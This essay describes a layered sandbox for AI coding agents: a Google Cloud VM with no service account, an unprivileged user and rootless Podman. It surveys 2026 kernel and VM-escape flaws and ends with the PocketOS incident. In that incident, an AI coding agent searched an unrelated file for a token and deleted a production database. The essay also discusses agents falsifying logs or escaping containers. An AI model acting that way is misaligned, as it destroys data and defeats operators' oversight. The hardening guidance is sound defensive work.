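Firecracker doesn't support graphics or accelerators, according to AWS, so its microVMs can't use a GPU. A recent preview feature allows devices to be added to a running microVM, but *Firecracker v1.16.0* lists only simulated disks, memory and network cards. QEMU and another small monitor, Cloud Hypervisor, can give a VM direct use of a physical GPU. Most coding agents don't need one, because the model they call runs on someone else's computers. For an agent that needs a GPU to train models or test graphics software, a full VM is a better choice than Firecracker.

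A rented cloud machine is usually a VM already, and some clouds don't let customers nest another VM inside it. Others do, but the extra layer slows the inner VM. Amazon moved Lambda to whole physical servers when it adopted Firecracker, and Vercel rents such servers too. Smaller users can choose a cloud that permits nesting or use gVisor, whose default method doesn't need hardware virtualization. Users who rent a separate VM for each agent don't need nesting, because the provider's hypervisor already isolates each VM from other customers' machines.

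## Combining them: an unprivileged user on a dedicated VM, running rootless containers

A rented VM is an ordinary Linux machine, so its owner can create a separate user and have that user run rootless containers. An agent in one of those containers has to get past the container, the account, the VM's kernel and the provider's hypervisor to reach anything outside, unless it finds a credential or an open network route. GNOME, the Linux desktop project, uses the two inner layers, the container and the account, for its automated builds. According to dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), each build machine has a dedicated Podman account with its own range of subordinate user IDs.

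In the example below, alice keeps her code and her Google Cloud login on her laptop, and the agent gets a machine called `agent-vm`. The same plan works on AWS with a separate account in place of the project.

### The project and the machine

Alice creates a project, links it to a billing account and turns on Google's Compute Engine service. She then creates the VM from her laptop:

```bash
gcloud projects create agent-sandbox-7391

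gcloud compute instances create agent-vm \
  --project=agent-sandbox-7391 --zone=europe-west1-b \
  --machine-type=e2-standard-4 \
  --image-family=debian-13 --image-project=debian-cloud \
  --create-disk=name=agent-home,device-name=agent-home,size=40GB \
  --no-service-account --no-scopes
```

The last line matters most. Google calls the identity attached to a machine a service account. According to *GCP* (Lee, 2022), every new VM gets one by default with the Editor role, which can change most things in the project. Newer projects may give that account fewer permissions, but alice doesn't need to check, because her VM has no service account.

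Google Cloud's *Create a VM that uses a user-managed service account* recommends attaching a service account with narrow roles to any machine whose software calls Google's APIs. This agent only writes and tests code, so its VM doesn't need a service account. If the VM had one, any process on it could request the account's tokens by default, even a process running as the low-privilege user `nobody`, according to *Google Cloud Limit metadata server access to specific Windows users or processes* (2021).

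Most of Google's images include the `gcloud` tool. Alice should never sign in with it on the VM, because that would leave her own cloud credentials on the agent's machine.

A new project's network isn't connected to the company's other private networks unless someone connects them. The project also makes cleanup simple for alice, since deleting it deletes everything in it.

### The agent's account

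Alice connects with `gcloud compute ssh`, which gives her an account with sudo rights, and runs:

```bash
sudo apt update
sudo apt install podman uidmap passt systemd-container

# No password, no SSH key and no sudo rights
sudo useradd --create-home --shell /bin/bash agent

# Put the account's home directory on the second disk
sudo mkfs.ext4 /dev/disk/by-id/google-agent-home
echo '/dev/disk/by-id/google-agent-home /home/agent ext4 defaults 0 2' \
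  | sudo tee -a /etc/fstab
sudo mount /home/agent
sudo chown agent:agent /home/agent
sudo chmod 700 /home/agent /home/alice
```

She creates the account by hand because Google's software normally gives sudo rights to accounts it creates from SSH keys in the project's settings.

The second disk limits everything in the account's home directory to 40 GB, including the container files that a quota on the agent's user ID would miss. If the agent fills that disk, the operating system and its logs still have space on the first. An agent that escaped its container could write to `/var/tmp` on the first disk, so a cautious administrator would add a quota there.

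Next, alice checks the subordinate ranges:

```bash
grep -E '^(alice|agent):' /etc/subuid /etc/subgid
```

```text
/etc/subuid:alice:100000:65536
/etc/subuid:agent:165536:65536
/etc/subgid:alice:100000:65536
/etc/subgid:agent:165536:65536
```

`useradd` normally assigns a range automatically, and here alice's account got the first one. Debian's *rootless_tutorial.md*, a copy of Podman's tutorial, shows how to add the range 100000–165535 by hand. On this machine, that command would give the agent the same range as alice. Running `podman system migrate` after any change stops the account's containers so they can restart with the new range.

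The limits on memory, processor time and processes go in a file that only root can edit:

```ini
# /etc/systemd/system/user-1001.slice.d/limits.conf
[Slice]
MemoryMax=12G
CPUQuota=300%
TasksMax=1000
```

The number 1001 is the agent's user ID, which `id -u agent` prints. According to *user@.service* in CS50's copy of the systemd manual, these limits cover both the account's login sessions and its background services. The VM has 16 GB of memory and four virtual processors, so alice still has 4 GB and one processor for logging in and stopping a runaway job.

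```bash
sudo systemctl daemon-reload
sudo loginctl enable-linger agent
```

The second command turns on lingering, so the agent can keep running after logout. It also makes systemd start the account's service manager at boot, according to the Arch Linux documentation.

### The container

The agent needs a folder for incoming work, which it can only read, and a folder for results:

```bash
sudo install -d -o alice /srv/agent-in
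sudo install -d -o agent -g agent /home/agent/out
```

Alice also needs an image containing the agent program and the project's tools. She copies its build instructions to `/srv/agent-in/image` and opens a session as the agent with `sudo machinectl shell agent@`. This counts as a proper login, so the account's limits apply. In that session she runs:

```bash
podman build -t agent-tools:1 /srv/agent-in/image

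# Store the key for the model without showing it on the screen
read -rs KEY
printf %s "$KEY" | podman secret create model-key -
unset KEY
```

She then leaves the session and, as administrator, describes the container in a Quadlet file. Quadlet is the part of Podman that turns these files into systemd services.

```ini
# /etc/containers/systemd/users/1001/worker.container
[Unit]
Description=Coding agent

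[Container]
Image=localhost/agent-tools:1
Pull=never
ContainerName=worker
Exec=run-agent
Volume=/srv/agent-in:/in:ro
Volume=/home/agent/out:/out
Volume=work:/work
Secret=model-key,type=env,target=MODEL_API_KEY
PidsLimit=400
NoNewPrivileges=true

[Service]
Restart=on-failure

[Install]
WantedBy=default.target
```

`run-agent` stands for whichever agent program alice uses. `Pull=never` makes Podman use the image she built rather than download one. `PidsLimit` replaces Podman's default limit of 2,048 processes, and `NoNewPrivileges` stops programs from gaining rights through special file permissions. The agent is still root inside the container, so it can install packages.

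The file keeps Podman's default user mapping because the agent couldn't write its results to `/home/agent/out` under the stricter `nomap` mode. The file doesn't set a network, so Podman gives the container its own network rather than the VM's.

Alice starts the service and leaves it running:

```bash
sudo systemctl --user --machine=agent@ daemon-reload
sudo systemctl --user --machine=agent@ start worker
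```

If systemd can't find `worker.service`, the file may contain a mistake or a setting that the installed version of Podman doesn't support. Running this as the agent prints the error:

```bash
/usr/lib/systemd/system-generators/podman-system-generator --user --dryrun
```

Podman reads the file from this folder only for user 1001, and only root can edit it. But Podman also reads Quadlet files from the account's home directory, so an agent that escaped the container could start other containers with looser settings. The account-wide limits would still apply to those containers, which is why alice doesn't rely on the container's settings alone.

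If the tests need a database, alice can add a second Quadlet file for it. If the agent must create containers itself, she can run the agent program directly in the account, without a container.

### Checking that it works

Alice runs `sudo -l -U agent` from her own account, which should report that the agent may not run sudo. She then opens a session as the agent and tries the rest:

```bash
ls /home/alice

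M=http://metadata.google.internal/computeMetadata/v1/instance
curl -H 'Metadata-Flavor: Google' $M/name
curl -H 'Metadata-Flavor: Google' $M/service-accounts/default/token

podman exec worker cat /proc/self/uid_map
cat /sys/fs/cgroup/user.slice/user-1001.slice/memory.max
df -h /home/agent
echo test | tee -a /var/log/journal/*/user-1001.journal
```

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Read alice's home directory | Permission denied |
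| Ask the metadata service for the machine's name | `agent-vm` |
| Ask it for a credential | A 404 error, because there is no service account |
| Look up the user mapping | `0 1001 1`, then `1 165536 65536` |
| Read the memory limit | `12884901888`, which is 12 GB in bytes |
| Read the size of the home disk | About 40 GB |
| Write to the log file | Permission denied |

The check also requests the machine's name because a credential request can fail even when the machine has a role, if the metadata service is temporarily unreachable. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM and Amazon EC2* suggests a similar pair of requests on Amazon's cloud, first for the hostname and then for the `iam` section, which should be missing if the machine has no role. These requests don't detect the keys for AWS's built-in identity role, which are in a different section.

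Finally, alice restarts the VM and runs `sudo systemctl --user --machine=agent@ is-active worker`. If the answer is `active`, lingering works.

### Getting work in and out

The VM has no login for GitHub or any other code host. Alice sends a copy of the project to the VM as a Git bundle, a single file that contains commits and branch names, and collects a branch the same way.

```bash
# On the laptop: send the main branch
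git bundle create project.bundle main
scp project.bundle agent-vm:/srv/agent-in/

# In the container: the agent works on a new branch
git clone -b main /in/project.bundle /work/project
cd /work/project
git switch -c fix-build
# (the agent edits, tests and commits)
git bundle create /out/result.bundle main..fix-build

# On the laptop: fetch the branch and read the changes
ssh agent-vm 'sudo -u agent cat /home/agent/out/result.bundle' > result.bundle
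git fetch result.bundle fix-build:review/fix-build
git diff main...review/fix-build
```

These commands assume that alice has defined `agent-vm` as a host alias in her SSH configuration. She should leave SSH agent forwarding off, because it would let anyone with root on the VM use her keys while she is connected.

A bundle is safer than a shared folder because it doesn't include Git's settings or hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically), and Alice never has to run Git in a folder the agent controls. But the first bundle contains the whole history of the main branch, including any password someone committed and later deleted. If the history may contain secrets, `git archive` can export just the current files, and the agent can return its changes as a patch.

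Alice should read the changes before running the code or pushing the branch. Many projects have a build service that tests every pushed branch and often has access to deployment keys, so she should check any changes to that service's settings especially carefully.

### Keeping the logs

Podman sends the container's output to the system journal by default. The agent's account can read its own entries but can't edit them, though it can add misleading ones or write so much that the journal deletes old entries to make room. Anyone who gained root on the VM could change any entry.

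The logs therefore need a second home. A separate machine can fetch them every five minutes:

```bash
ssh agent-vm 'sudo journalctl -o json --since=-10min' \
  > "agent-vm-$(date +%F-%H%M).json"
```

Each file overlaps with the last, so one failed transfer loses nothing. The log machine holds the key for the connection, so the VM needs no credential. Google's logging service would require a service account on the VM, which alice deliberately left out. An attacker with root on the VM could falsify or stop new entries, but could not alter the copies already on the log machine.

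The journal records only what the agent program prints. Linux's audit system can record every program the user account starts, which is useful if the agent misreports what it did.

### Stopping, revoking and rebuilding

Alice can stop the container, the whole account or the machine:

```bash
# On the VM: stop the container
sudo systemctl --user --machine=agent@ stop worker

# On the VM: stop everything the account is running
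sudo loginctl disable-linger agent
sudo loginctl terminate-user agent

# On the laptop: stop the machine but keep its disks
gcloud compute instances stop agent-vm \
  --project=agent-sandbox-7391 --zone=europe-west1-b
```

The last command is the safest choice after a suspected break-in because it doesn't rely on any software inside the VM. The account-level commands are weaker than they look because, according to *Systemd Linger* (2026), an ordinary user can typically turn lingering back on for their own account. After running them, alice should check the setting again.

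Stopping the machine doesn't cancel credentials. This setup should have only one, the key for the model, which alice cancels with the model's provider. Because the agent can read that key, it should be separate from her other keys and have its own spending limit. She also changes any password that was in the project copy.

To rebuild, alice deletes the VM, creates another and runs the setup commands from a script on her laptop. She then sends it a fresh copy of the project with any reviewed changes. She doesn't reattach the old home disk, because it could bring a malicious program back. If she wants to investigate, she saves a snapshot of both disks before deleting them.

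### Six failures under five arrangements

The table shows what each failure could damage. In the first three arrangements, the agent runs on its owner's laptop: in the owner's account with an administrator's cloud key, in its own Linux account, or in a rootless container that the owner starts with only the project folder mounted. In the VM arrangement, the agent is root on a machine with no cloud role and works on a copy of the project. The combined arrangement is the setup described above.

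| Failure | Broad credentials | Separate user | Rootless container | VM | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletion | The owner's files and the cloud account | The shared project and the agent's files | The mounted project and the container | The project copy and the whole VM | The project copy and the agent's files |
| Found secret | Every key the owner has | Keys in the project or in files open to all users | Keys in the project or passed to the container | Any key on the VM, including an administrator's | The model key and any in the project copy |
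| Malicious package | Runs as the owner | Runs as the agent | Runs in the container | Can control the VM | Runs in the container |
| Kernel flaw | The laptop | The laptop | The laptop, or sometimes only the container | Little new | The VM |
| Runaway spending | Cloud machines, up to the quota, and model use | Model use | Model use | Model use and outgoing data | Model use and outgoing data |
| Attack on neighbouring machines | Anything the owner's keys or network can reach | The owner's network and the laptop's local services | The owner's network | The project's network and the internet | The same, but the agent can't remove the VM's firewall rules |

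In the deletion row, the VM alone offers less protection than the combination, because an agent with root can delete the operating system and local logs along with the project copy. In the combination, the agent can delete only what its account can write to, and alice can still log in to see what happened. In both cases, the original project is safe on her laptop.

A malicious package in a shared project can also reach the owner later by changing a script that the owner then runs. The VM arrangements prevent this only if the owner reviews the returned changes before running anything.

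In the kernel-flaw row, the VM-only arrangement is marked "Little new" because the agent is already root there, so a flaw that turns an ordinary user into root gains it almost nothing. The rootless container's entry is mixed because a user namespace limits the damage from only some kernel flaws. In dragonsreach.it's test, the flaw gave an attacker root inside the container, but outside it the process was still the unprivileged Podman account. The test had turned off the container's system-call filter, so the filter can't explain the result.

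An agent in any of the four confined arrangements can't create cloud machines, but it can still spend money by calling a model. A loop that calls an expensive model overnight costs the same inside a VM as outside it. Most clouds also charge for outgoing data, so even a VM with a fixed hourly price can lead to an unexpected bill.

The separate project protects neighbouring machines more than the container does, because the container doesn't keep the agent off the rest of the network. In the combined setup, firewall rules on the VM hold unless the agent gains root, provided they also cover the agent's subordinate ID range. The operator still has to decide which destinations to allow.

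### Are the inner layers redundant?

Some developers think a dedicated VM is enough. The setup from metachris.dev gives the VM's user passwordless sudo and turns off the approval prompts in Claude Code, Gemini and Codex. If the VM contains only the agent and a copy of one project, an agent that takes it over gains very little. The owner can delete the VM and doesn't have to deal with user mappings or packages that won't install.

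I find this argument convincing for a VM that runs one job and then disappears.

 It is weaker for a machine that stays in use, because the VM then holds other things worth protecting.

Two agents with root on one VM can read each other's work, while separate accounts keep them apart unless one exploits a flaw. Containers alone separate them less well. After the test, dragonsreach.it added a warning that an attacker could alter a program in memory and affect other containers built from the same image layers. GNOME is looking into running each build in a new microVM, which would remove the problem.

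An agent with root can also rewrite the local journal and falsify whatever the log machine collects next. Without root, it first has to exploit a flaw to gain it, and the attempt may leave a trace in the log machine's copies.

Protecting the administrator may be the best reason to run the agent as a separate user. Alice, the administrator, logs in to the VM, types commands and sometimes copies files from it. An agent with root can replace the programs she runs there, record what she types, or capture a token if she carelessly signs in to another service from the VM. An agent in an ordinary account can't do these things unless it gains root.

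The inner layers also make the VM harder to escape. Attacks on a hypervisor's simulated devices often require control of the guest kernel, which an agent with root has from the start. Fedora Magazine tells readers to run the agent as an unprivileged user even inside a microVM, and warns that a microVM "is not a bulletproof boundary".

The four measures differ in how much security each adds to the others. Without the VM, a kernel flaw could expose alice's laptop. Attaching a powerful cloud role would remove much of the protection, because the agent could reach the cloud account without escaping the container or the VM. The separate user takes only a few commands to create and protects the logs, the firewall rules and the administrator. The container adds the least security of the four, though it can limit the damage from some kernel flaws. Its main benefit is practical, since the agent can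 install any software as root inside it without having root on the VM. If alice replaces the VM after every job, she could reasonably leave the container out and install the project's packages herself before the agent starts.

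## Does a shared kernel hold?

A separate Linux account and a rootless container both share a kernel with everything else on the machine, so one flaw in that kernel can break the isolation of either. Researchers published a long series of such flaws in 2026, and people who host untrusted code disagree about how to respond.

Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that Depthfirst, a security company that uses AI to find flaws, says containers are no longer a safe boundary. The company argues that AI can now write an exploit as soon as a flaw becomes public, while Linux distributions take much longer to ship the fix. It advises moving untrusted code to microVMs. One person who works on GNOME's build machines, writing at dragonsreach.it, is also considering microVMs but thinks rootless containers still make an attack much harder than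 running a single command.

The two sides have different attackers in mind. Depthfirst worries about hostile code on a server that many customers share. A developer's own agent mostly works on familiar code and has no reason to attack the kernel, so the likelier danger is a malicious package that comes with an exploit. The package needs only one exploit that works on that machine when it runs. How often such exploits appear and how long machines stay vulnerable therefore matter to both sides.

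### The kernel flaws of 2026

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which the security company Theori disclosed on 29 April, let an ordinary user become root. *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* (Srnka, 2026) reports that a 732-byte script did this reliably on essentially every Linux system shipped since 2017. On an unpatched machine, a separate Linux account gave no protection against a program that included the script.

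Related flaws followed within days. AWS published *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) on 7 May and *"Fragnesia" Local Privilege Escalation report* (2026) on 13 May. Amazon Linux was unaffected by Fragnesia because it doesn't include the optional kernel code that the published exploit used.

By early July, UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* had eight entries for flaws that could give an ordinary user root access, plus one for a VM escape. Every entry had a public exploit and a patch. The tracker marked two, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll, as exploited in real attacks. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* then added two more, Frag Escape and Frag Gap, both reported that month.

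Depthfirst counted 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. That count is a poor measure of how many ways there are out of a container, because a CVE number identifies a published flaw, whatever its effect. One AWS kernel update, *ALAS2023-2026-2110*, lists separate CVE numbers for a deadlock in the auditing code and for mistakes in several specialised network protocols. A deadlock can freeze a machine, but it doesn't normally give anyone root, and many machines never run those protocols. About a dozen flaws have known routes to root, equal to 0.2% of Depthfirst's total.

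The other 99.8% aren't necessarily harmless, because nobody has seriously tried to exploit most of them. XBOW, a company that automates security testing, found a flaw (CVE-2026-72018) that human reviewers had thought too weak to matter, and its AI system used the flaw to gain root access. So the count is higher than the number of known escapes, but it may include many flaws that allow escapes nobody has worked out yet.

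It isn't clear how many of the year's flaws AI found. XBOW says its system did most of the work on that flaw, from choosing where to look to developing the exploit. Other announcements don't always describe how the flaw was found, and "found with AI" can mean anything from a fully automatic search to a researcher asking a model about some code. AI also helps defenders. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026) carries a headline crediting AI with making Linux 7.4 "much healthier". A burst of discoveries could eventually make the kernel safer, but only on machines that get the fixes.

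Patches can take a while. AWS published its Copy Fail bulletin a week after disclosure and still marked the issue as ongoing on 26 May, nearly three weeks later. Some kernel versions never get a fix. The Copy Fail patch reached the 6.19 series but not the 6.17 series that Fedora 43 first shipped with, according to dragonsreach.it, so those users had to move to a newer series. Depthfirst disclosed a container escape it had found (CVE-2026-80521) in August, and said some time later that the latest Ubuntu release still had no patch for it. In at least one other case, a working exploit was public before the flaw had a CVE number or a fix, according to Linux Pro Magazine, so even an administrator who installed every update on the day it appeared would have been exposed.

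### Copy Fail inside rootless Podman

Dragonsreach.it tested GNOME's build setup against a kernel flaw called Copy Fail. On a virtual machine with a vulnerable kernel, the author started a rootless container from an account called `podman`, as GNOME does, and ran the public exploit as an ordinary user inside the container.

That user became root, but only inside the container. The kernel's mapping showed that this root was user 1000 on the host, the `podman` account, and the host's process list showed a program started in the container under that account. The author concludes that the attacker could not have changed the host's system files, read its stored passwords or interfered with other users' programs. This follows from how user namespaces work, although the post doesn't describe any attempt to attack the host from inside the container.

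The public exploit was also written to gain root on an ordinary machine, and the author ran it unchanged. An adapted version could reach other containers built from the same image and do the damage that the author warned about a day later. Linux keeps recently used files in memory, where those containers share them, and Copy Fail could alter the in-memory copy of a file that the attacker had permission only to read. The attacker would still need to know which images the machine used and which programs the other jobs would start, which is hard for a stranger to learn but easier for an agent that runs on the same machine every day.

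When one host runs several agents, each should therefore have its own account, because each account normally keeps its own copies of container images, and changing one copy in memory shouldn't affect another. A read-only mount also protects less than it appears to. In the combined setup described earlier, the container can read the folder of incoming work but not write to it, yet on an unpatched kernel Copy Fail might have let the agent alter what other programs saw there.

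The author also suggests that rootless containers would stop other kernel flaws "like Copy Fail". That is true of flaws that give the attacker root by ordinary means, because the kernel still applies its own rules to the new root user, but not of every flaw that lets an attacker take control of the kernel itself. UW–Madison describes Frag Escape and Frag Gap as errors that corrupt kernel memory. An attacker who can use such an error to take control of the kernel can change its records of who is root, including the user mapping. The Podman test therefore shows that rootless containers can turn one serious kind of flaw into a minor one, but not how often they would do so.

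### Do user namespaces make things worse?

Rootless containers need user namespaces, which critics say add more ways to attack a system than they remove. A process that is root inside a namespace has no root powers on the host, but the host's kernel still carries out its requests, including some that it normally refuses to ordinary users. A flaw in the kernel code that handles those requests can affect the whole machine.

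In *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary*, Edera tried 40 kernel operations from an unprivileged container on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. Edera sells a stronger form of isolation, so it has an interest in the result. The container could reach 8 of the operations without a new user namespace and 27 with one. The additional operations included mounting file systems and writing firewall rules. Edera also tried to create 20 types of network device, and every attempt reached the code for that device.

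Edera listed more than 40 kernel flaws from 2020 to 2025 for which user namespaces mattered, 18 of them in the firewall code. It says in one place that exploiting any of these flaws required user namespaces, and in another that user namespaces only made some of them much easier to exploit. Either way, the list is good evidence that the extra kernel code exposed by user namespaces has been a source of escapes.

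The test is less informative about an agent in a rootless container with default settings, because Edera's container could create a new namespace and gain all of root's powers inside it. Edera notes that Docker's default filter has blocked this since version 20.10. Podman's defaults also give container root only a short list of powers. The added exposure mainly affects the account outside the container, which must be able to create namespaces to run Podman. An agent that escapes into that account can then try to exploit the extra kernel code.

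The 2026 flaws don't all point the same way:

- Copy Fail didn't need user namespaces, and the user mapping contained the version that dragonsreach.it tested.
- Dirty Frag had several routes, and one of them depended on user namespaces. AWS's advice for blocking that route is to turn them off, which also stops rootless Podman and rootless Docker.
- XBOW's flaw required permission to administer the whole machine's network. Root in a rootless container doesn't have that permission, but a privileged container started by the real root may.

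For many of the others, the tracker doesn't record whether user namespaces played a part, so there is no overall score for the year.

By default, Ubuntu lets only approved programs use user namespaces. This can stop an exploit that tries to create its own namespace, while leaving browsers and container tools working. But an account that can run Podman can get a namespace through it, so the restriction helps most where the agent has a plain Linux account and no container tools. An owner who uses that arrangement could turn user namespaces off entirely, after checking that nothing else on the machine needs them (Bubblewrap often does).

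Edera itself accepts that user namespaces reduce the damage from some flaws, and that the trade-off might be worthwhile on a single-tenant machine, which is where most developers' agents run. For someone who needs containers, the alternative to rootless ones is a conventional Docker daemon running as root, so the case for rootless remains strong. Leaving user namespaces on has no benefit for someone who doesn't need containers.

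Removing unused kernel code helps in either case. AWS's Dirty Frag bulletin gives a command that stops the kernel from loading further optional modules until the next restart. On a laptop this would soon break something, such as support for a newly attached device. The command is much more practical on a VM that does one job, provided the owner runs it after Podman has started and loaded the modules it needs.

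### Virtual machines had escapes too

Supporters of VMs could point to Copy Fail as a flaw that their boundary stopped. Srnka wrote the day after its disclosure that the sandboxes of E2B, the hosting company, were unaffected by design. Over the following months, researchers found several flaws that crossed the VM boundary itself:

| Flaw | What a guest could do | Hosts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5747 (April) | Crash Firecracker, and possibly run code on the host under further conditions | Several Firecracker versions |
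| ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | Run commands on the host with the kernel's rights | KVM on ARM processors |
| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359, July) | Take over the host | KVM on Intel and AMD, where guests can run VMs of their own |
| A networking flaw without a nickname (August) | Crash the host | Hosts with certain virtual network devices |
| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | Escape to the host | KVM on Intel and AMD |
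| PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999, October) | Read the host's memory, and in a laboratory become root on the host | Hosts using Linux's usual virtual networking |

Details of the Firecracker flaw come from AWS, details of ITScape from VPNCentral's *PoC Released for ITScape Linux Kernel KVM Escape Vulnerability*, and details of Zapscape from The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape*.

The Januscape flaw had been in KVM since 2010. Most VMs never use the affected code because modern processors do that work in hardware, according to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*. Nesting, or running one VM inside another, brings the old code back into use. Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaw, said the danger was greatest in public clouds that offer nesting to untrusted customers, as Linux Pro Magazine reported in July. Someone who runs a KVM host at home can avoid this risk by leaving nesting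 off, which is reasonable unless an agent needs to start VMs.

PwnEscape is more troubling because the flaw was in the host kernel's ordinary networking code, which handles packets from guests, rather than in KVM or Firecracker. The earlier code counts for QEMU and Firecracker exclude this code. Gerke, in *PwnEscape hebelt die Isolation von VMs aus*, traces the flaw to a kernel version from 2008. The unnamed flaw from August was in virtual networking too. Zhang (2026), in *Linux kernel*, explains that an earlier fix for a similar problem had covered one path through the code and missed another. The PwnEscape patch also may not be the last in its area, since the developer responsible calls it an extra safeguard and plans a fuller check.

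No one demonstrated a complete takeover of production cloud servers with PwnEscape, although news reports sometimes described it that way. On Vercel's live machines, the researcher Paulos Yibelo showed only that a guest could read pieces of the host's memory, about 32 bytes per packet, which could still expose another customer's secrets. Yibelo's team became root on a host in its own laboratory, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, and no one had reported a malicious attack. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* adds that the laboratory ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, the wrapper that confines it. The demonstration therefore doesn't show how far an attacker would get on a properly configured host.

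Assessments also differ on whether the attacker needs special privileges inside the guest. The Linux kernel's security team rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE rated it 8.8 because they assume an attacker needs some privileges there. The Firecracker flaw from April clearly did require root in the guest. Such requirements strengthen the case for running the agent as an ordinary user even inside a VM.

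### Vercel's challenge, and the price of an escape

Yibelo found PwnEscape while competing in Vercel's two-week, $1 million challenge, which began on 18 August. Vercel offered between $1,000 and $50,000 for each report and required a live demonstration. The top award was for reading or changing another customer's data. According to Yibelo's *PwnEscape*, this was the only Critical finding in the final tally. Yibelo also reported a separate way around the sandbox's network restrictions.

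One critical flaw in two weeks is a decent result for a service that had invited anyone to attack it, but it also means a well-built microVM sandbox had a serious hole its operators didn't know about. The result can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many capable people tried, and for how long. Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had used an open-weight AI model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model didn't escape, but it mapped the guest's kernel, built a VM to test its ideas and wrote a program to search for crashes. Vercel reports only this one attempt, and stronger models could do better.

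Bounties offer another rough comparison. Google paid Kim $250,000 for Januscape, according to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*. At the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in May, a researcher earned $200,000 for breaking out of a VM on VMware's ESXi and into another customer's, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026). Childs's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) lists a $7,000 prize for an exploit of Red Hat Linux at the same contest. One of the two bugs in that exploit was already known, so the prizes aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that buyers consider VM escapes rarer or more valuable.

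Finding such a flaw may no longer be expensive. PwnEscape took three days and less than $700 of AI use, not counting the time of the people who used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the kernel's source code and test ideas. Several engineers complained that Vercel's $50,000 reward was far too little for a flaw that affected so many companies, and Vercel's chief technology officer agreed that the industry should have a shared fund for such cases. If rewards stay well below what criminals would pay while the cost of searching falls, VMs' good record could get worse.

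### Comparing the two records

The flaws described here include at least twelve that might give an ordinary account root access, and four that let a guest run code on a KVM host. No host could have had all four, because ITScape affects only ARM processors, while Januscape and Zapscape affect only Intel and AMD processors.

Suppose each flaw leaves a machine exposed for ten days, from the day a working exploit is public to the day the owner restarts into a fixed kernel, and these periods don't overlap. Twelve flaws would leave a shared kernel exposed for 120 days, or 33% of the year. Three would leave an Intel or AMD host exposed for 30 days, or 8%. Ten days is an assumption, and both percentages are too high for most machines, because few run all the affected code. The four-to-one ratio is more useful than either figure, though it depends on which flaws researchers chose to look for and publicise.

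VMs have little advantage in patching speed. PwnEscape was a Linux kernel flaw, and its fix had to go through the same distributions as the fix for Copy Fail. Linux's networking developers accepted the patch on 8 October, and it entered the main kernel on 14 October, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*. Debian and Amazon Linux shipped fixed kernels, but Ubuntu and SUSE were still working on theirs at the end of the month.

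The bigger difference is that the provider has to fix a flaw in a VM's host, because nothing inside the guest can. Amazon said that PwnEscape didn't affect its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services and that customers didn't need to do anything. Among smaller providers, Netcup began restarting its servers to install the fix, while Hetzner put a temporary filter in place. A developer who rents a VM depends on this kind of response and can't easily check it.

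The severity of an escape depends on what the escaping code can reach. Security teams rate VM escapes as very severe because a cloud server may hold many customers' data. For the owner of a single agent, though, an escape from an account or container on their own laptop can be worse than an escape from a rented VM. An agent that breaks out of a rented VM reaches the provider's server, but the owner's SSH keys are still on the laptop. An agent that uses a kernel flaw to break out of an account or container on that laptop reaches the keys. A VM on the laptop is harder to escape than a container, but an escape would expose the same keys.

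On this evidence, a shared kernel is good enough to contain an agent's mistakes and most malicious packages, which look for readable keys rather than attack the kernel. It is a poor choice for running strangers' code beside anything valuable, and a doubtful one for any machine whose owner is slow to install updates. The VM boundary failed less often in 2026, and usually under narrower conditions. A VM is therefore preferable where a breach would do serious harm, though its record doesn't justify leaving valuable credentials on the host.

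### What would settle it

Lists of published flaws can't fully settle the argument, because they partly reflect where people have looked. Januscape, a flaw in KVM, went unpublished for 16 years, and during that time the lists made KVM look safer than it was.

A fair test would give the same attackers the same budget and time to break out of a plain account, a rootless container with its default filter, and a microVM with its jailer, all on fully patched machines. It would have to count failed attempts as well as successes, and record what the attacker could reach after each escape. Using capable AI agents as the attackers would make the test cheap enough to repeat with every new kernel and model. Bounty programmes already supply part of this data for VMs, but they mostly publish the successes.

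Distributions could publish, for each serious flaw, the number of days between the first public exploit and the fixed package. Hosting companies could add how long they then took to restart their servers. These figures would replace the ten-day guess above, and they might show that a well-maintained shared kernel is safer than a neglected VM host.

For an ordinary developer, the most important missing figure is how often an agent's session contains code that attacks the kernel. Companies that host millions of sandboxes are well placed to count the attempts. If the rate is one session in ten million, a developer with one agent and a patched laptop has little reason to give up the convenience of a shared kernel. If it is one in ten thousand, a company that runs thousands of sessions a day should expect an attack every few days or more often, and would be reckless to rely on a shared kernel.

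## Can cloud permissions be cut narrowly enough in practice?

Hardly anyone opposes narrow permissions in principle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to match an agent's permissions to its current task and asks cloud platforms to provide isolated environments. Sceptics doubt that busy people will write detailed policies, choose narrow tokens, and find old broad tokens before an agent does. Their best evidence comes from two incidents, one at a small software company and one at Amazon.

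### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which led its host, Railway, to extend the 48-hour undo to its API. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, says the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where PocketOS tests changes, when it came across a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway storage volume, and searched for a token that would let it do so. It found one in a file unrelated to the task and deleted the production volume with a single call, in nine seconds.

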